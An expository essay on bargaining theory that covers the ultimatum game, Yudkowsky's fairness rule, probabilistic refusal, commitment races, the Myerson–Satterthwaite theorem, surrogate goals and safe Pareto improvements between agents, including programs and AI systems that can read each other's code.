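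A responder might refuse a low offer to influence what proposers offer, to punish unfairness or out of habit, and acceptance rates alone can't distinguish these reasons. An experiment could separate the first from the other two by telling responders that the proposer didn't know they could refuse. Someone who refuses only because proposers foresee it would then accept $2, while someone acting from anger or habit would probably still refuse.

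## Accepting an unequal bargain only when both sides lose by it

Refusing low offers can lead to better ones, but two bargainers who both hold out for a fair share may disagree about what is fair. If each refuses anything less, they get no deal, even when their ideas of fairness are only a cent apart. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a way for such bargainers to reach a deal without rewarding anyone for asking for more.

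### The offer of 9 and 14

His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma of exactly four rounds between two programs, here called Row and Column. Each can read the other's code, so they can make binding agreements as two FairBots do. Each gets 8 points if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate.

After reading Row's code, Column offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one if Row cooperates in all four. Row would get 3 + 3 + 3 + 0 = 9 and Column 3 + 3 + 3 + 5 = 14. If Column foresees that Row will refuse, she defects in every round and both get 8.

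If Row refuses, it gets 8 points instead of 9, and both players move off the Pareto boundary, where the bargain of 9 and 14 lies. A CDT program that treats the offer as fixed accepts, because 9 is more than 8. Yudkowsky thinks Row should obviously refuse, because every opponent who can read the code of a program that accepts 9 will offer it 9 instead of 12.

Whether Row does better by refusing depends on his opponents. Suppose a share *p* of them would offer full cooperation if they foresaw a refusal, while the rest would defect throughout. Refusing then earns Row 12*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 + 4*p* on average, and accepting earns him 9. Refusing is better if more than a quarter of his opponents would adjust their offers.

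### Yudkowsky's rule

Row needs some idea of the fair point, which here is 12 each. Under Yudkowsky's rule, Row may accept less than he would get at his fair point only if Column also gets less than she would there. If bargaining fails, the same test applies to mutual defection, so Row may end up with less than 8 only if Column does too. This second part rules out paying a blackmailer, because paying leaves the victim worse off and the blackmailer better off than if they had never dealt with each other.

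Suppose Column sincerely believes that the fair division is 11 for Row and 13 for her. (The 13 is rounded up from 12⅔, the most she could get while Row gets 11.) She would reject 12 each as indignantly as Row rejects 9 and 14.

If Row accepted 11 points for himself and 13 for Column, Column would get 1 point more than at Row's fair point. Other players would then have a reason to adopt ideas of fairness that favour themselves, so the rule forbids it. But Row can accept 10 for himself and 11 for Column. He gets 2 points less than at his fair point and Column gets 1 point less, so she would have done better to agree with him about what is fair. Column can accept this outcome on the same grounds, because Row gets less than the 11 she considers fair for him. Both still do better than the 8 they would each get without a deal.

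Yudkowsky suggests that each player prepare a list of outcomes, starting at the fair point and getting steadily worse for both. His example is 100 each, then 98 and 99, then 96 and 98. In that list, the other side loses half a point for every point that the player loses. If Row and Column both follow this pattern, their conditions are

Column's points ≤ 12 − ½ × (12 − Row's points)

Row's points ≤ 11 − ½ × (13 − Column's points)

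and the best outcome that meets both is exactly 10 and 11. Changing the penalty of one half changes the result:

| Points the other side must lose per point of shortfall | Row gets | Column gets |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 8 | 9 |
| 1/2 | 10 | 11 |
| 1/10 | 10.89 | 11.89 |
| 0 | 11 | 12 |

At 3/4, Row does no better than if the talks had failed.

The penalty must also account for what the other side can do elsewhere. Suppose a seller thinks $100 is a fair price for 100 paperclips, and a buyer insists on paying 80 cents each. Selling her only 50 at that price doesn't penalize her if the shop next door follows the same policy, because she can buy the other 50 there and get all 100 for $80.

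### Armstrong's proposal

The last row of the table shows a version with no penalty, which Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong writer, proposed in a comment on the post. Each side receives what the other thinks fair for it, so both do better, with Row getting 11 instead of 10 and Column getting 12 instead of 11. Another commenter noticed that each player gains by lowering its own penalty, since any penalty on the other side also reduces the player's own share. If both players kept lowering their penalties, they would end up with Armstrong's outcome minus a vanishingly small amount.

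The objection is that Column then loses nothing by demanding more. If she claims that the fair division is 9 for Row and 14 for her, Armstrong's method still gives her 12 but reduces Row's payoff from 11 to 9. She could do this out of spite, by mistake or to extract concessions. One commenter used the name "pirates" for players who choose the option that is worse for everyone else when their own payoff is the same either way.

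If a few of Column's opponents accepted 9 for themselves and 14 for her, she would also have a positive reason to make the claim, because she would get 14 from them and still get 12 from everyone else. With a penalty of 1/10, she would get only 11.7 from Row, so she would gain by making the claim only if more than 13% of her opponents accepted it. With a penalty of one half, the threshold would be 43%.

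Armstrong's defenders replied that threats are possible under any arrangement. Even if a coin toss let one player dictate the outcome, each could still offer to be a kinder dictator in return for the same promise. If Row reliably ignores threats, Column can't gain by changing her claim to put pressure on him, so any penalty is wasteful. The commenter who worried about pirates agreed that the penalty could shrink towards zero between programs that read each other perfectly, but it needs to be larger when they trust each other less. A small penalty seems better for most players. At 1/10, Row and Column each get only 0.11 points less than in Armstrong's outcome, and neither can inflate a demand without losing points.

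### Fair sets

Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, turned Yudkowsky's idea into a procedure for any finite number of players, developed with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. Each player has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure keeps only the outcomes in everyone's fair set and picks one that is Pareto optimal among them. "Fair" has a narrower meaning here than usual, because a player may consider it fair to exploit others.

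If players could choose any fair sets, the sets might have no outcome in common. Garrabrant therefore requires that, whatever the other players do, each player has some response, possibly randomised, that leaves it unexploited. Any mixture of two such responses must also leave it unexploited, and the set of such responses must not change abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which John Nash used to prove that equilibria exist, then guarantees that the fair sets share at least one outcome. At least one of the shared outcomes is therefore Pareto optimal among them.

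Garrabrant's examples use a simpler Prisoner's Dilemma, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*, Row gets 2*q* − *p* and Column gets 2*p* − *q*. Each player gets 1 under full cooperation and 0 under mutual defection. If each player objects only to getting less than the other, both accept only outcomes where *p* = *q*, and the best of these is full cooperation.

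In his second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Row's fair point is then 1.1 for himself and 0.8 for Column, and Column's is the reverse. Both charge a penalty of 1/10. For every point by which Row falls short of 1.1, Column must fall at least 0.1 short of 0.8:

0.8 − (2*p* − *q*) ≥ 0.1 × (1.1 − (2*q* − *p*))

This simplifies to *p* ≤ (40*q* + 23)/70. Column's condition is the same with *p* and *q* exchanged. The best outcome that satisfies both has *p* = *q*, so 70*p* = 40*p* + 23 and *p* = 23/30. Each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets 0.77, compared with 1 from full cooperation.

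Most of this loss comes from the players' ideas of fairness. Without any penalty, each would get the 0.8 that the other allows it, so the penalty lowers each player's payoff by only about 0.03. Both would prefer full cooperation, but each would consider itself exploited under it, because the other would get more than 0.8.

The procedure doesn't always determine a single outcome. If Column considers every outcome in which she cooperates fair, and Row objects only to cooperating more than Column does, the procedure allows all of those outcomes, whether Row cooperates fully or exploits her completely.

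Bystanders can also cause problems. In a follow-up to *Cooperative Oracles*, Garrabrant adds a third player who takes no actions and whose utility falls whenever the total for the other two rises. Any change that helps Row and Column then hurts the bystander, so even mutual defection counts as Pareto optimal. Garrabrant solves this by settling the outcome for Row and Column first, because neither's utility depends on what the bystander does. But a commenter pointed out that if the bystander had to give a ten-billionth of a point to one of them, each would depend on him slightly and the problem would return. Garrabrant agreed and said that he and his colleagues had not worked out a solution.

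### Refusing at random

Row can also make a demand of 9 for him and 14 for Column unprofitable by accepting it only some of the time. If he accepts with probability *a*, and both get 8 when he refuses, Column expects 14*a* + 8(1 − *a*). This is less than the 12 she would get at his fair point if *a* is below 2/3. If Row accepts slightly less than two thirds of the time, he expects almost 8.67, compared with 8 if he always refuses.

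A commenter under the 2013 post suggested that Row accept 11 for himself and 13 for Column with 80% probability, which gives Row 10.4 and Column 12 on average. At 80%, Column neither gains nor loses by her demand. The commenter added that Row could accept a little less often, so that Column loses by it.

Yudkowsky proposes the same kind of policy for the ultimatum game with $10. A responder who considers $5 fair accepts any offer of $5 or more, and accepts a lower offer of *x* dollars with probability slightly under 5/(10 − *x*), namely that fraction raised to the power 1.01. The table rounds each probability to a whole per cent.

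| Offer | Accepted | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Lost on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $4 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 | $1.70 |
| $3 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 | $2.90 |
| $1 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 | $4.50 |

The proposer earns slightly less on average with each lower offer, so he has no reason to offer less than $5. If he honestly believes that $4.99 is fair, he loses almost nothing, because the responder accepts that offer about 99.8% of the time. If the responder rejected everything under $5, both would lose their share of the $10 over a one-cent difference.

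Other policies can also make $5 the proposer's best offer, but most waste more money. A commenter on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (Samin, 2024) suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. Under that policy, the proposer's best offer is still $5, but the responder would accept it only half the time and would accept $4 only 40% of the time.

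A proposer can use the same method against a responder who insists on $9. Yudkowsky would have him offer $9 at most 55% of the time, and otherwise $1, which she refuses. She then gets at most $4.95 on average, so she would have done better to ask for $5.

If some responders are softer than others, the firm ones have to refuse more often. In Yudkowsky's example, most responders accept $3 with 70% probability, so offering it to them earns a proposer $4.90 on average. But some "doves" accept it 90% of the time, so offering it to them earns $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, offering $3 earns more than an even split. Yudkowsky suggests that this could explain why the Californian students in the experiment he cites accepted $3 only 45% of the time, less often than under his formula.

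Samin also applies random refusal to threats. In Arbital's blackmail case, the blackmailer demands 10 bitcoins. Suppose publication would hurt each side as much as losing 100 bitcoins. If the victim pays with probability just under 10/11, the blackmailer expects to lose slightly by making the threat. If he makes it anyway, she loses about 18 bitcoins on average, instead of the 100 she would lose by always refusing. Her policy therefore beats always paying if he foresees it more than about 45% of the time, compared with 90% for always refusing. To choose the probability, she needs to know how much publication would hurt him. Samin advises someone who knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs never to give in.

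Random refusal works only if a refusal is final. Suppose a proposer offers $1 and can offer $5 if the responder refuses. The responder accepts the $1 offer 55% of the time and the $5 offer whenever she sees it. The proposer expects 0.55 × $9 + 0.45 × $5 = $7.20, while the responder expects only $2.80. Samin proposes rejecting every early offer and randomising only over the last one. But one reader objected that the other side may have an honest reason to come back with a better offer, such as discovering that its alternatives are worse than it thought. A responder who refuses to reopen talks loses those deals, but if she does reopen them, she can't always tell whether the other side has made such a discovery or is using a bargaining tactic.

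The other side must also believe that the refusal is random. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a risk analyst at a financial technology company who promised to stay with 100% probability after a top performance rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The analyst got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The boss never saw the roll. The analyst had offered a way to verify it, but the company thought that was unnecessary, which suggests an unusual degree of trust. Another reader objected that a fixed minimum would give a rational boss the same incentive, while a published chance of success might encourage an optimistic boss to make a low offer and hope it is accepted. That objection is right when both sides already agree about what is fair, but randomising has an advantage when they don't.

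### Where the fair point comes from

Yudkowsky's rule specifies what to do once a player has a fair point, but not how to find one. In 2013, he assumed a "magical" definition of fairness. On his later page about the ultimatum game, he acknowledges that nobody has derived the solution from scratch in any plausible formal system, and that fairness looks arbitrary starting from basic principles of decision theory. When a reader of Samin's post asked for a version of logical decision theory that would yield these results mathematically, another reader recalled Yudkowsky calling this an open problem.

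TDT and UDT don't supply the missing definition of fairness. A TDT responder accepts even $1, while a UDT responder rejects anything less than $9 if a CDT proposer can predict her. Fairness becomes useful when both players are updateless, because they can't both have $9, but UDT doesn't imply that they should settle on $5 each.

Yudkowsky defends a shared fair point as stable. If everyone else thinks a responder's fair share is $5, she can't gain by believing it is more or less. But the same would be true of $2. Proposers who considered $2 fair would make sure a responder who demanded $5 got less than $2 on average, and a responder who accepted less than $2 would get less. The rule can stabilise an unequal convention as well as an equal one, much as the folk theorem allows for both fair and extortionate bargains. A player also can't safely find the right convention by adjusting her fair point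 whenever others refuse her terms, since they could then move it by refusing.

The numbers in the game don't identify an equal division either, because utilities have no common scale. Doubling all of Column's utilities doesn't change what she prefers or does, but it turns 12 each into 12 and 24, and the lopsided bargain into 9 and 28. Yudkowsky's rule still works after this change, because it depends only on whether each player gets less than at the fair point, and the acceptance probabilities stay the same. But the players can't choose the fair point by looking for equal numbers.

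Cooperative game theory offers several ways to choose an outcome. *Unifying Bargaining* covers the Nash bargaining solution, the Shapley value and the CoCo value. The Nash solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a deal. In the four-round game, payoffs of 12 each give a product of 4 × 4 = 16, while payoffs of 9 and 14 give 1 × 6 = 6. Doubling Column's utilities doubles both products, so the choice stays the same. In *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, Gupta, Murthy and colleagues propose a method for a mediator who can't see or compare utilities and knows only the direction in which each party would most like to change the outcome.

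The choice of fair point also affects what counts as a threat. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?* (2026) asks why a proposer who had planned to offer $1 should give in to a responder who says she will leave them both with nothing unless he offers $5. Her policy looks much like the blackmail that logical decision theorists are supposed to ignore, because she hurts herself by refusing and announces the policy only because she expects it to change his offer. One answer is that holding out for a fair share isn't a threat, whereas holding out for $9 is. That matches most people's intuitions, but it means a player must know what is fair before she can tell which demands to resist.

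Reasonable methods of finding a fair split can give different answers. Suppose the proposer values each dollar equally, while the responder is cautious about risk and her utility is the square root of the dollars she gets. The Nash solution then gives her $3.33, because that maximises (10 − *x*) × √*x*, where *x* is her share. A Shapley division of the money itself gives her $5. If the proposer uses the first method and the responder uses the second, he offers $3.33 and she accepts slightly less than 75% of the time. Neither is trying to exploit the other, but they lose the whole $10 in about one game out of four.

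## Incompatible demands and the recovery of lost value

When two bargainers fail to agree and get nothing, each could have had something. If both sides can see an outcome that is better for each of them, a good decision theory should get them there. This test doesn't depend on anyone's idea of fairness. CDT fails it in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and the logical theories can fail it in bargaining, sometimes where CDT would not.

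### Two demands for eight

Suppose that Row and Column have 10 to divide. Each either presses for 8 or yields, without seeing what the other does.

| | Column yields | Column presses |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| Row presses | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this kind of game Chicken. Three of its four outcomes divide the full 10 between the players and so lie on the Pareto boundary. The fourth, in which both players press, lies below it.

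If an agent thinks the other will yield with probability *q*, pressing is worth 8*q* and yielding is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 3*q*. Pressing is better when *q* is above 0.4. Two agents who each put *q* at 0.5 expect 4 from pressing and 3.5 from yielding, so both press and get nothing.

More accurate beliefs would not remove the loss. If exactly 40% of a population yields, pressing and yielding both earn 3.2 on average, so nobody gains by switching, but both agents still press in 36% of pairs.

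Two copies of a UDT program avoid the loss if they know they are copies. Either both yield and get 5 each or both press and get nothing, so they yield. The problem arises between agents that reason differently or start from different priors.

### Racing to commit

If Row announces first that he has pressed, a CDT Column yields, because she gets 2 by yielding and 0 by pressing. Row gets the other 8, so the pair still divides the whole 10.

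A UDT Column chooses the policy that was best before the announcement. Suppose that a share *r* of the Rows she might meet foresee her policy and adapt to it, while the rest always press. If she always presses, the adaptable Rows yield and she averages 8*r*. If she gives way to pressing, every Row presses and she gets 2. Always pressing is better when *r* is above 25%. Because she is updateless, she will then press even after hearing that this Row has pressed, and both will get nothing, whereas giving way would have left Row with 8 and her with 2.

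Row can protect himself in the same way, by refusing to let any forecast of Column's policy affect his own. Anthony DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two updateless agents who ignore each other's demands are again playing simultaneous Chicken, and that nothing guarantees they start with the same prior.

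In a commitment race, each party gains by fixing its demand before learning the other's. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AI systems that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in 60% before finding out that their demands conflict.

The obvious remedy is a conditional commitment, such as "demand 60% unless the other side has already made an incompatible demand". DiGiovanni's *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why an agent might reject it. Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server, and Bob can read it before choosing his own. If Bob looks, he probably intends to adapt to what he finds, so Alice gains by having her program demand more from anyone who has looked. If Bob doesn't look but writes a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands clash, Alice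 also gains by having her program check for that feature and demand more when it finds it.

Bob must therefore choose between a safe but poor deal and a gamble on a better one. In the game above, looking gets him 2, while pressing without looking gets him 8*q* on average, so he should gamble if he thinks Alice will yield more than a quarter of the time.

### Whether a fair policy is enough

A common answer to commitment races is to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands with some probability, as in Yudkowsky's policy for the ultimatum game. If Row considers 5 fair and Column presses for 8, he gives way slightly less than 5/8 of the time, so that she averages just under 5. If Column adapts to this policy, she yields and both get 5. If she presses regardless, Row averages about 1.25, less than the 2 he would get by always giving way, and the pair loses about 3.75 of the 10 on average.

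DiGiovanni argues that the fair policy solves the problem only if the counterpart adopts it too or chooses her own policy in response to it. He doubts that an agent can count on either. Row doesn't choose his policy in response to Column's, because that would let her exploit him, and she may refuse to respond to his policy for the same reason.

Row would need to believe that nearly all capable agents make bargaining decisions the same way to count on Column to adopt the fair policy without communication. Sharing a decision theory isn't enough, because two agents that both try to follow UDT may still model the problem or approximate the theory differently, or notice different evidence about each other.

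DiGiovanni answers several arguments that capable agents will converge. One is that rational agents will have accurate beliefs because they can study each other's past behaviour. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that learning can lead players to a Nash equilibrium, but their result concerns players who meet repeatedly, and the most important bargain may happen only once. DiGiovanni adds that past choices may come from encounters with much lower stakes, and that the other agent has probably changed its beliefs since then.

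Another reply is that a rational agent can predict other rational agents by looking at its own reasoning. DiGiovanni thinks it more likely that rational agents fall into several clusters and that this method works only within a cluster. A third possibility is that one way of bargaining is the most effective, so every capable agent ends up using it. But how well a way of bargaining works depends on whom the agent meets. Agents that learned among pushovers and agents that learned among hardliners could both be highly capable and still make incompatible demands.

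DiGiovanni claims only that convergence isn't guaranteed, and these answers show that. He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because more kinds of agent accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict. Convergence on *some* equilibrium would also help less than it sounds, because in the pressing game, 8 and 2 and the mixture that wastes more than a third of the value are both equilibria.

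DiGiovanni has a separate objection to Yudkowsky's other proposal, in which each side lists outcomes that get steadily worse for both until the lists meet. A well-intentioned agent, Friendly, might face Clippy, which has alien goals and expects Friendly to back down. If Clippy joins the procedure, Friendly has less to fear from disagreement and may demand more, so Clippy stays out. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had stayed out, but it would then have to prove what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

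### Hidden values

Even agents that want to cooperate may miss the Pareto boundary if they can't see each other's utilities. Stuart Armstrong showed on LessWrong that a bargaining method that always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome from the players' stated utilities will, in some games, reward a player for misstating them. (A method that lets one player dictate the outcome is an exception, but hardly a bargain.)

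Under the Nash bargaining solution, for example, the risk-averse responder from the ultimatum game gets $3.33 of the $10. If she claims to value every dollar equally, she gets $5. Her lie wastes no money here, because the two still divide the whole $10. In games with more varied outcomes, a method that relies on false utilities can select an outcome even though both players would prefer a different one.

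In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a stronger result about private information. Suppose a mediator asks a buyer and a seller what a car is worth to them and orders a sale whenever the buyer's figure is higher. The mediator charges the buyer the seller's figure, so she has no reason to understate her value, and pays the seller the buyer's figure, so he has no reason to overstate his. If the car is worth $8,000 to her and $5,000 to him, she pays $5,000, he receives $8,000, and the mediator has to cover the $3,000 difference.

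Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that other schemes have this problem too. If the two values are independent and either could be the higher, no scheme can complete every worthwhile sale while giving both sides a reason to be honest, letting either side walk away, and needing no outside money.

The loss can be moderate. If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $9,600, perfect trading would create $1,600 per pair on average, and the best possible scheme creates $1,350. That scheme allows a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $2,400. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail as a result, but they are the least valuable ones.

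The theorem assumes that each party can withdraw after learning its own value. Economists have known since 1979 that efficient and honest trade is possible without a subsidy if the parties commit before learning their values. Two updateless agents might keep to such an arrangement without a contract, since each follows the policy that looked best before it learned its value. They could then recover value that ordinary bargainers lose.

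Programs that can read each other's code may have no private information left. The impossibility results then no longer apply, and the folk theorem for program games guarantees efficient equilibria. But there are many of them, and two programs can still make incompatible demands.

### Surrogate goals

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. The agents may still make incompatible demands, but the resulting conflict does less harm. They don't have to agree on what is fair or even predict what they would otherwise have done.

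The idea began with surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post. An agent with a surrogate goal cares about something its owner doesn't value, so that others will threaten that thing instead of what the owner values.

For example, suppose a gang demands 10 from a firm and threatens to burn down its warehouse. The fire would cost the firm 100 and the gang 5.

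1. The firm's negotiator pays 60% of the time. The gang expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, and the firm expects to lose 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 100 = 46.
2. The firm appoints a new negotiator, perhaps a program, that wants to protect a worthless heap of scrap as much as the warehouse. It is equally likely to pay under either threat.
3. Burning the scrap would cost the gang 4.9, slightly less than burning the warehouse. Threatening the scrap is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4.9 = 4.04, and the gang switches to that threat.
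4. The firm now expects to lose only the 6 that it pays on average, because it doesn't care about the scrap.

The gang demands the same amount and gets it equally often, so neither side has lost bargaining power. The surrogate goal protects the firm only if the firm gives in as readily as before. If the new negotiator paid only half the time to save the scrap, the gang would expect a payoff of 2.55 and go back to threatening the warehouse.

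*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalizes the idea to games in which the original players send representatives to play for them and can jointly agree to give those representatives different goals. Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the justification. Giving the negotiator a surrogate goal is better for the firm than the default of telling the negotiator what the firm truly values, but a third instruction might be better than both. If the gang can foresee the firm's policy, the firm might lose nothing by telling the negotiator never to pay.

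### Renegotiation and the payoff bound

Agents can also keep their goals and agree to hold a lottery instead of fighting. Suppose that countries A and B both want a territory worth 100. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 in the fighting. War is then worth 40 to A and 20 to B. A lottery that gives A a 60% chance of getting the territory, and B a 40% chance, is worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

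But a lottery with equal chances is worth 50 to each, which also beats war for both. If A insists on the first lottery and B on the second, they may fight anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) offer a partial solution for programs that read each other. In their example, two AI assistants choose a time for their principals to meet. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both get 0.

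Each principal can submit a program that always demands her favourite slot. This earns 3 if the other program gives way and 0 if it doesn't, while giving way always earns 1. She should therefore insist if she thinks the other will give way more than a third of the time. If both principals think so, both programs insist and they never meet.

A renegotiation program would handle the clash as follows.

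1. It checks whether the other program also renegotiates. If not, it plays its original strategy.
2. If so, it works out what would happen if both original strategies met.
3. If that outcome is inefficient, it compares the improvement it would accept with the one the other program would accept.
4. If the two match, both programs carry out the improvement. Otherwise, they keep to the original outcome.

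In this example, both programs might name the third slot, which gives each principal 1 instead of 0. A principal loses nothing by adding this renegotiation procedure if she expects the other program to treat hers no worse for having it. The procedure applies only when the original strategies clash and both sides accept the same replacement.

To make a match more likely, each program can offer a set of acceptable outcomes, and a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome that appears in both sets. The set should depend on the other program. If Row always included the third slot, the rule might pick it even when Column would have accepted an outcome better for Row. Row should include it only against a Column with whom he would otherwise do worse.

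DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, each player is willing to extend its set far enough to guarantee that each side gets at least what it would get in its least preferred efficient outcome. They call this pair of minimum payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. Falling back to it gives the other side no more than that side would have got by surrendering completely, so a player can offer it without rewarding the other side for standing firm.

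| Bargain | Payoffs if demands clash | Guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing or yielding over 10 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Scheduling a meeting | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Dividing $10 with demands from $1 to $9 | $0, $0 | $1, $1 |
| The territory, if either side could surrender all of it | 40, 20 | 0, 0 |

The guarantee is most valuable when conflict is worse for everyone than giving in completely, as in a nuclear war. It doesn't help the two countries, because each would rather fight than hand over the territory. It also falls far short of full efficiency in the pressing game, where the guaranteed payoffs add up to 4 out of 10. A stronger guarantee would need different assumptions, since DiGiovanni and colleagues show that some beliefs consistent with theirs leave players with no more than the minimum.

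### When each side would take part

In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton list the proof's assumptions. The agents must know each other's payoffs and possible strategies, be able to verify that the other's commitment is genuine, and commit independently. Neither agent may believe that offering a fallback will make the other bargain harder.

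Independence means that each agent either thinks its own commitment is almost no evidence about the other's or ignores that evidence, as a CDT agent would. The proof therefore doesn't cover agents who cooperate because they regard their decisions as linked. It also doesn't require a logical decision theory, so CDT agents could use the same method to recover value.

The condition about harder bargaining is the most delicate. In the pressing game, suppose each agent thinks the other will yield with probability 30%. Without a fallback, yielding has an expected payoff of 2.9 and pressing 2.4, so both yield and get 5 each. Now suppose both know a clash would give them 2 each instead of nothing. The expected payoff of pressing rises to 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 2 = 3.8, so both press and get 2 each instead of 5. The fallback makes neither agent worse off for any given pair of strategies, but knowing about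 it can change which strategies they choose.

In the research agenda, which the Center on Long-Term Risk published in April 2026, DiGiovanni compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. He describes two conditions that might prevent it.

The first, participation independence, requires an agent to make the same demand whether or not its counterpart takes part. Agents can easily satisfy this when they commit without seeing each other's choice. The two agents who switched to pressing satisfy it, since each would have pressed even if its counterpart had secretly opted out.

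The second condition, foreknowledge independence, requires an agent to make the same demand it would have made had it known beforehand that its counterpart would not take part. The two agents violate this condition because each would have yielded without the fallback. Researchers haven't settled whether the condition is necessary, but the example suggests that it matters a great deal, at least when the agents would otherwise have reached an efficient outcome.

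The agenda names other gaps:

- **Timing.** The published proof assumes simultaneous commitments. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument survives without this assumption, but the researchers still need to check it.
- **Crude information.** An agent may avoid studying its counterpart closely, for fear of being exploited, and look only at whether the counterpart uses safe Pareto improvements at all. It might then bargain harder against those that do.
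- **An unconditional offer.** The algorithm in the 2024 paper offers its fallback even to programs that have raised their demands, which invites exploitation. Making the offer conditional looks like a straightforward repair, but DiGiovanni says it needs confirmation.
- **Proof of what would have happened.** Each agent must verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, because a counterpart may only need to verify that the agent's goals have changed.

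Surrogate goals also have a timing problem, since they may work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. An agent that already cares about the scrap has a reason to avoid demands that would provoke threats against it, but an owner who sets the demands first, knowing that only scrap is at stake, does not.

Agents could also rule out these improvements by accident. In DiGiovanni's example, developers forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war made it impossible to ask anyone, the system could no longer adopt a surrogate goal.

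### Promises that outsiders can check

People and governments usually can't show each other how they would have decided. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) therefore look for safe Pareto improvements that rely only on promises whose violation an observer could detect afterwards. Courts or concern for reputation could then enforce these promises.

In the main example, two countries dispute a newly ice-free seaway. Each can announce a claim to the disputed part or send its navy. If both announce, each gets 2. If only one sends its navy, that country gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, each gets −10. Each country could also claim the whole seaway, including the other's waters, but claiming only the disputed part is always better for a country acting alone.

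Each country is confident of getting its 5, so they can't agree on a fixed division. Instead, they agree that each will write "announce" or "navy" on a piece of paper and that they will reveal their choices at the same time. These choices have no effect by themselves, but the countries have promised to carry out a particular plan for each combination.

| Written choices | Payoffs if played for real | Payoffs from the promised plan |
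|---|---|---|
| Both "announce" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| First "navy", second "announce" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| First "announce", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

Each new payoff is 0.6 times the old one plus 2. (The paper lists −5.5 in the last row, but its formula gives −4, which the countries could produce by tossing a coin to decide whether both announce or both send navies.) The plans can give higher payoffs because they use outcomes that neither country would reach alone. If both claim the whole seaway but only one sends its navy, the payoffs are 8 and −1, totaling 7 instead of 5. If they do this two thirds of the time and reverse roles the rest of the time, the average payoffs are 5 and 2.

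Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the strategic problem, so we can reasonably expect each country to write down what it would have done for real. If so, neither country is worse off whatever they write, and at least one is better off. If only one writes "navy", it still gets 5 while the other gets 2 instead of 0. If both or neither write it, both gain.

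This method can't help in the pressing game. The 8–2 and 2–8 divisions are already efficient, so their payoffs would have to stay the same. The formula would then have to multiply by 1 and add 0, and the players would still get nothing if their demands clashed.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that stronger commitments help in such cases. If both players can credibly reveal what they would have done and jointly promise an outcome for each combination of those choices, an improvement exists whenever some inefficient outcome remains after they discard every dominated strategy. In the pressing game, they could replace the outcome of mutual pressing with 5 each and keep all other outcomes the same. But it is hard to credibly reveal what one would have done, and the promise of 5 each would give both players an even stronger reason to press.

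They also study disarmament, in which players promise not to use certain actions. Deciding whether any such promise would be a safe improvement is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But a fast method exists for their token games, where a promised plan may include a lottery, as in the seaway example.

### Dividing without rewarding threats

A safe Pareto improvement makes conflict less harmful but leaves the original demands unchanged, so an agent with a frightening threat still gets more. Some methods of division directly reward threats. The CoCo value, for players who can pay each other, gives each player half of the largest total they could earn together, then shifts the split toward whoever would come out ahead if each tried to outdo the other. If two equally placed players can earn 10 together, each gets 5. If Row also has a button that destroys 6 of Column's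 payoff without reducing his own, he gets 8 and she gets 2, which gives him a reason to seek the power to do even more damage.

Diffractor, a LessWrong writer, proposed the ROSE value in 2022 as a more threat-resistant alternative. In the same example, it leaves both players with 5 however destructive the buttons are. Macé and colleagues observe that Diffractor's solution starts from the same guaranteed minimum as theirs but doesn't explain how agents would come to agree on it.

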